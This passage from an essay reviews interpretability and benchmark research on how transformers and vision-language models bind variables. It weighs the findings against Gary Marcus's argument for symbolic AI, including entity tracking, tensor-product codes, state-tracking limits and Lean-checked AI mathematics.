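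Models that answer questions about images also use order to bind. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that in five Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral models, most of the information about which object is where comes from the image encoder, not the language model. Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected up to 55% of the models' errors on photographs of everyday scenes.

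The study closest to Marcus's own tests is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In it, Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, the patterns from the infant experiment, followed by an incomplete third. Each example used different tokens, picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

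Yang and colleagues then compared texts in which the same token filled different variables, such as the last token in "x y x" (an A) and in "y x x" (a B). Their interventions revealed a three-step process:

1. Heads in early layers mark the third token of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier token it repeats.
2. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which variable comes next in the incomplete example.
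3. Heads in later layers find the token that fills that variable and copy it.

This is good evidence for an operation over variables, because the first two steps work whatever tokens fill A and B. But every token was already in the model's vocabulary, so the test doesn't show what happens with a wholly new symbol.

### How training produces binding

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that tracked how binding developed from the start of training. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 lines of assignments, such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", followed by a query for one variable's value. To answer, the model had to follow up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones.

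At first the model guessed digits and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model had learned to pick numbers from the first two lines of the program, where the answer often was. Much later it rose above 99.9%. Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, traced the effect, and found that attention heads passed the number from one assignment to the next. The vectors at each position acted as a memory that later layers could read from and write to. The early shortcut survived, and the general method overrode it only when the shortcut would fail. The test programs used the same 26 letters and ten digits as the training programs, so the result shows generalization only to new combinations of familiar symbols.

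*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) suggests that variable binding in transformers depends more on the training data than on attention. Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They then swapped the internal signals for "A" and "B" and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. By the time the models had learned the task, this flip rate was 0% for those trained with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens and ten rules instead of two, it was 95%. Diverse data seem to force the network to learn the rule by making shortcuts based on particular tokens less useful.

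A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. In a harder test, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, and Li and Webb then reversed the roles. The network without attention did badly with 100 tokens but perfectly with 10,000. This counts against Marcus's stronger claim, that a network will not extend a rule to a familiar item in an unfamiliar use. But the network isn't quite the kind he criticized. It uses the same learned vector for a token at every input position and for the output, so what it learns about the token in one role can carry over to another.

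### Symbols absent from training

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) tested the case Marcus considered decisive, in which the symbols never occur in training. They proved that standard networks without attention fail in this case no matter how much training data they get. The proof uses the same symmetry as the identity theorem for two-letter words.

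Transformers can succeed when the answer is a fixed label. Suppose the task is to output +1 for identical pairs and −1 for different ones. One can write a small table for each pair, with a 1 wherever the symbols at two positions match:

```
CC:  1 1      CD:  1 0
     1 1           0 1
```

The table for CC is the same as for AA or any other identical pair, even if C never appeared in training. Attention multiplies the vectors at different positions together, so it gives the network access to this information. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error on unseen symbols is at most

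C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where C is a constant, n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance of failure one is willing to accept (apart from a term that shrinks rapidly with n), and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. More examples alone aren't enough, because the second term shrinks only as diversity grows. The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer learns, but their experiments with ordinary transformers showed the same improvement with more data.

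Copying an unseen symbol is harder because the network also has to output it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained transformers to answer A with A, B with B and so on, then tested them on a new symbol. The transformers failed, and using vectors with more dimensions made the problem worse. Early in training, the weights change almost entirely along the directions of the training symbols' vectors. In high dimensions, a new symbol's random vector is nearly perpendicular to all of these, so the changes barely affect how the network processes it. This is close to Marcus's training independence, but it concerns directions rather than units. The formal proof covers only the start of training in a model with a single attention layer.

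Adding one parameter to each attention head fixes the problem. The parameter multiplies an identity matrix, which is added to the weights that carry a value to the output, so that any vector can pass through unchanged. The single connection in Marcus's one-unit network let numbers pass through unchanged in the same way. Pretraining may produce something similar, because some heads in the trained GPT-2 had weights resembling this modification.

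This problem rarely arises for language models in practice. A model whose vocabulary lacks "blicket" splits the word into shorter tokens, perhaps "bl", "ick" and "et", each of which appeared in many other words during training. To complete "a blicket is a ...", it copies these familiar tokens in a new order. This goes beyond what Elman's network did, but it is a different task from copying a token that never occurred in training.

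### Bindings that change

Bindings often change as a text goes on, and the open models that researchers have examined don't seem to keep an up-to-date record of them all. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that describe seven boxes and then add, remove or move objects. Simple classifiers were trained to read the contents of the boxes from CodeLlama-13B's activity at the end of the text. They could tell what was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), but they located objects across all the boxes with less than 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%). The model apparently gathers the relevant facts only when it reaches the question.

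A failed classifier can't prove that information is absent, but an intervention study supports the same conclusion. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) examined four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In one text, box R holds a rabbit and box S a sock, and then the two boxes swap contents. When asked about box R, the models redirect the search to box S's original object and retrieve "sock" from its first mention, rather than rewriting the two bindings after the swap. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of answers right, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

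Removal works less reliably. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks a removed object as gone without regard to which box it left. This works on the standard test, where each object occurs only once. They predicted that it would fail on three new kinds of text, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer:

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
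| Removes a hat from box 0 when the hat is in box 3, then asks about box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Removes a pill from box 0 when box 3 also holds a pill, then asks about box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Removes a peach from box 1 and puts it in box 0, then asks about box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the "removed" mark corrected 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two cases, so the mark caused most of them. These are binding failures because the model records that something was removed but doesn't retain where it was removed from. The larger model did better, especially in the last case, so these failures may not persist in the strongest models.

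### Capacity and long sequences

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many bindings a model can hold when the bindings don't change. They listed pairs of names and tasks, added distracting text, and asked the model for one person's task. They defined K₅₀ as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew roughly as N^0.82, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8.

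The exponent's 95% interval is wide, from 0.67 to 1.25, and size is not the only factor. In a coarser test of 30 open models, the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The median was 3 pairs for models with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. Extending the curve to frontier models, which are far larger and use different training methods, would be guesswork.

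For those models, the best evidence comes from direct tests. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has four levels of difficulty. In programming terms, they are:

1. giving a variable a permanent value, such as x = 4;
2. replacing that value with another, such as x = 2;
3. computing a new value from the old one, such as x = x + 5;
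4. taking the value from another variable, as when x and y swap.

The frontier models tested, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy dropped sharply as the sequences grew longer and was close to zero on the hardest problems. The best models can now handle simple assignment, but long chains of dependent changes remain a serious obstacle.

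There are theoretical reasons to expect this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however many changes it must follow. If a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds, no fixed transformer can solve the fourth level at every length in a single pass. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each token, have an advantage here. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, keeps its state in a matrix S, and updates it for each key k and value v as follows:

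new S = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

The product kvᵀ is Smolensky's tensor product of the key and the value. If α and β are 1 and the key has length 1, the first term erases the key's old value and the second stores the new one. In theory, a version of this network that allows β up to 2 can solve all four levels. When trained directly on StateBench, models with recurrent components handled much longer sequences on the first three levels but had only limited success on the fourth.

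A transformer can get around the limit on a single pass by writing out intermediate steps, but errors still accumulate. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells and a series of operations, such as reflecting a region or moving objects until they hit an obstacle. The models could use up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, but no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate, got the entire grid right 95% of the time after one operation and 13% after 64. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each operation would get only about 4% of grids right after 64 (0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04). The decline is therefore consistent with a model that usually applies each rule correctly, but not reliably enough for long sequences.

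## Whether language models refute the argument or confirm it

Transformers learn variable binding through training, and both sides can cite this as support. Marcus's opponents can say that nobody built in any rules or registers, while Marcus can say that the networks succeeded only by developing something similar. The two sides still disagree about whether the networks contain symbols, what that would imply about human minds, how much the software around the network contributes, and whether unreliable binding makes a system less general.

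### Symbols inside the network

Most of the binding circuits that researchers have traced serve a single task. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for a code that many networks might share. Their candidate was coauthor Smolensky's tensor product, which multiplies each filler by its role and adds the results. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether networks use this code without being designed to.

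One of their examples is a network that reverses lists of letters. An encoder turns the list Q M Z into a single vector, E, and a decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The researchers decide what the roles might be, such as each letter's position in the list, and fit this formula:

E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b

Here f and r are the vectors for fillers and roles, and ⊗ is the multiplication that binds them. The matrix W and the vector b turn the resulting grid into a vector of the right length. Training adjusts f, r, W and b until the formula's vectors match the encoder's as closely as possible. The researchers then give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's and check whether the whole output is still correct.

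In ten networks of this kind, the output was correct at least 99.98% of the time when each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. Counting only from the left worked poorly, and so did giving every letter the same role. Identifying each letter's place by its two neighbors worked less well than counting from both ends, even though it had 729 roles to adjust instead of 21. The formula's success therefore doesn't come only from having enough adjustable numbers.

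McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to seven language models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took each model's vector for the period at the end of a sentence and trained a separate decoder to recover the sentence from it. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors when given the formula's vectors instead of the model's.

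That result doesn't show that the models use the code, so the researchers replaced the vectors in GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, for each problem and at every layer, then let the model write the answer. The six tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. On every task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

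They also edited single bindings by subtracting the formula's vector for one filler in its role and adding the vector for another. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 98% of the time. Other edits changed a role, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of intervention, mean accuracy was 90.3%.

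A network could pass these tests with a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while fitting the formula, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored each pair separately, the formula would have no basis for predicting the missing vectors. With n withheld pairs, it could at best order the n leftover items at random, which would be right one time in n!, or one in six for three pairs. The formula clearly did better than chance for almost every network. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and small transformers trained to interleave letters.

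The method has limits. The experimenters supply the roles, and the best ones for GPT-OSS came from a parser written for each task, which gave words labels such as "adjective modifying the object". A formula with rich roles can also fit a network that uses simpler ones. The major vector symbolic architectures are all special cases of the formula, so a good fit can't show whether a network uses full tensor products or one of the compressed versions. The study also describes the finished encoding without explaining how the network builds it.

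McCoy and colleagues consider three readings of their results. They reject the eliminative view because networks without built-in symbols developed symbolic structure anyway. They also reject the implementational view and favor Smolensky's limitivism, which holds that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. One reason is that the interventions usually worked, but not always. By itself this is weak evidence, because errors in the formula would cause some failures even if the network's own code were exact.

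McCoy and colleagues' better evidence comes from longer sentences. The decoder was trained on GPT-OSS's own vectors, yet it recovered 71% of sentences from those vectors and 96% from the formula's. They infer that the model has a noisy version of a code that the formula reproduces cleanly. But the model's vectors may also carry other information, and the formula's vectors may be easier to decode because they leave it out.

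Limitivism would be more than a matter of degree if the deviations from exact symbols did something useful. McCoy and colleagues think the deviations might let a network combine strict rules with the graded patterns that McClelland and Bybee emphasized, but their study doesn't test this.

Marcus accepts that symbol manipulation can be learned. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he replied to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He divided systems into those that start with symbol manipulation, those that can acquire it, and those that can't, and he put the deep learning systems of the time in the last group. That classification now looks wrong for simple binding, which transformers do acquire. But he also required the acquired machinery to be reliable, and his case is stronger on that point.

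A compositional code doesn't guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. They suggest that training may produce the code only for the combinations it covers. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns a separate vector for each word. In its vectors, king − man + woman roughly equals queen. But nothing in the program enforces this pattern, so if "queen" were missing from the training text, its vector would not fit the pattern. This limitation is close to what Marcus called training independence.

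The test with withheld pairs doesn't answer this worry, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the networks could have learned them in training. The test shows that the code is regular across combinations that training covered. Li and Webb's small network provides more direct evidence. It could put familiar tokens in new roles, but only when its training data were diverse enough.

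### What follows about minds

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from the systematicity of human thought that the mind manipulates symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference no longer works, because neural networks now have similar abilities to combine familiar parts in new ways, produce new structures, and learn rules from a few examples.

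On the second, they cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that doesn't appear in its training text. On the third, they point to meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Networks trained this way can learn simple artificial languages from a few examples. Networks still make errors that a symbol system would not, and a misspelling or a change of tone can alter a model's response to a dangerous request. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, people judge the validity of an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

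Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They think logic and grammar describe the problems a mind has to solve, while networks offer an increasingly complete account of how it approximates the solutions. This is compatible with Marcus's view that a working network may implement rules, and the DISCOVER results make the two positions harder to separate. If networks with these abilities turn out to contain symbolic structure, then inferring such structure from the abilities was a fair guess. McCoy, an author of both papers, concludes with his colleagues in the later one that symbols still belong in theories of advanced cognition. The inference to symbols that are innate, or that work exactly like a computer's, is harder to defend.

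The amount of training data limits what language models can show about children. According to Griffiths and colleagues, the models train on trillions of words, while people learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million. The models therefore train on at least 10,000 times as many words. Models trained on about as many words as people learn from have weaker linguistic abilities. So even if a network can develop symbols from experience alone, children may need some predisposition towards symbols to learn as quickly as they do.

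Another objection is that the models learn from text written by people, so they may inherit a structure that only symbol users could have produced. Griffiths and colleagues accept that the data matter in this way. But children also learn from people who already use language, mathematics and other symbolic systems, so this objection distinguishes models from children less clearly than the amount of data does. Marcus also based his case for innateness on his infant experiment. Dozens of studies replicated or extended it, but two multi-laboratory studies found no effect.

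### The network or the whole system

In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus maintains that his 2001 argument still holds and that AI needs explicit operations over variables alongside neural networks. He credits many recent successes to neurosymbolic systems, which combine the two. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he makes this case for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, citing a 3,167-line component in its leaked source code that matches patterns by methods he traces to classical symbolic AI.

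Agent software contains a lot of ordinary code, but that code may not be what makes the agent capable. Suppose the software lets a model copy a file from one folder to another. The copy command is symbolic and works exactly for any pair of folders. But the network still has to bind the values by choosing which folder is the source and which is the destination, and if it swaps them, the command will copy in the wrong direction.

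Others expect the hand-built parts to matter less over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods eventually outperform those that rely on knowledge their designers build in. In an interview quoted by Scientific American, he said that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element "is probably a mistake". Amalfi (2026) reports in *Gli agent harness affrontano la Bitter Lesson* that a new paper, *Freehand*, applies the same lesson to the software around agents. If stronger models do as well with less of this software, Marcus's explanation of their success will look weaker.

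Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof has to use each variable consistently from beginning to end. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's architecture, training or failure rate. He also objected that it had not explained how the system used Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. He thought the system might be a step toward general intelligence, or might only be a clever use of Lean with no generality.

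*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives some of the information Marcus wanted. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it got results on about 9% of them. Of these results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten, so Marcus's complaint about the procedure still applies.

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this amazing but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics. Few other fields have anything similar. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer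 Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

Marcus also criticized the proof for being 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Most of the original proof was therefore unnecessary, so its length is a poor measure of how much brute force the problem required.

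In these results, Lean mainly checks proofs written by a person or another program, though it can fill in some routine steps. Because it rejects incorrect attempts, the published proofs can hide how unreliable a model is. If only 1% of a model's attempts at a proof succeed, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct one, and Lean will identify it. The published proof will contain no errors, even if the model confused its variables in most of the other attempts.

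But filtering alone can't turn random guesses into proofs. If a proof takes 100 steps and each requires the right choice among ten options, random guessing will succeed about once in 10^100 attempts. Lean makes the search easier by rejecting invalid steps immediately, but it doesn't show whether a valid step leads toward the theorem. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each on average. That is enough for many attempts but not for a blind search on this scale, so the model must already have been producing mostly sensible steps.

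The uncertified proofs give some idea of how the models do without this filter. More than half of OpenAI's 372 results had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three results by October 10, four days after the release. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but none with them had.

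The comparison with Deep Blue also has a weakness, because Deep Blue was built to play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. Marcus's point about mathlib and Lean is stronger, since they would be of little use in medicine or business. The proofs show that a general-purpose network can maintain long chains of reasoning when a checker catches its mistakes, but they provide much less evidence about its reliability without a checker.

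### From weak binding to generality

Marcus's larger conclusion, that such networks cannot be generally intelligent, depends on why their binding fails. In 2025 he found support in an Apple study that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus recalls in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the models solved versions with few discs but failed on versions with more. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argued that even models designed to reason step by step could not reliably go beyond the kinds of problem they had trained on.

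The puzzle has a simple solution that uses variables. To move n discs from the source peg to the target peg, the player moves the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The player moves each smaller stack by the same rule, but "source", "target" and "spare" now refer to different pegs. A model that had this rule and applied it perfectly could solve the puzzle with any number of discs.

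But a collapse on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles is not enough to show that a model lacks the rule, because n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves and even a small error rate compounds. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 discs (127 moves), 36% of the time with 10 discs (1,023 moves), and less than 2% of the time with 12 discs (4,095 moves).

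Short problems with unusual contents are a better test for a missing rule, because small errors have little chance to build up. Some binding failures do occur on such problems, such as the Llama models' errors about which box had lost an object. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results on long series of grid operations are consistent with accumulating errors. The failures of the strongest tested models therefore look more like unreliability than like the complete lack of a rule, which is what Marcus found in the networks of the 1990s.

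Unreliability is easier to reduce, and scale helps somewhat. Larger models can hold more bindings at once, and the larger Llama model made fewer mistakes with the boxes. Marcus objects in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that a bigger model might solve a problem of one size and fail at the next size up. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs. They are probably right that scale alone won't produce perfect accuracy at every length, but people don't have that either. Few people can follow a sentence with several nested clauses, and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than a missing rule of grammar. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the same explanation may apply to some failures of neural networks.

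Writing out its steps helps a language model with the limits of memory, as it does for people, but long problems remain difficult because the model can still copy a value wrongly. Tools can remove more of the difficulty. A model can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi in a few lines, and a computer will carry out thousands of moves without confusing the pegs. The model has to get the bindings right once, in the program, rather than at every move.

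Marcus counts this as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, since code is symbolic and the models were unreliable without it. This is a fair point about the design of AI systems, but it weakens the inference from poor binding to a lack of generality. If a network can write correct programs for many kinds of problems, the combined system can be general even though the network alone is unreliable.

The difficulty remains for work that nobody can easily turn into a program or check automatically. A model that drafts a contract must track, over many pages, which party owes what to whom. If it swaps the buyer and the seller in one clause, the clause may still be grammatical and plausible, and no proof checker will catch the error.
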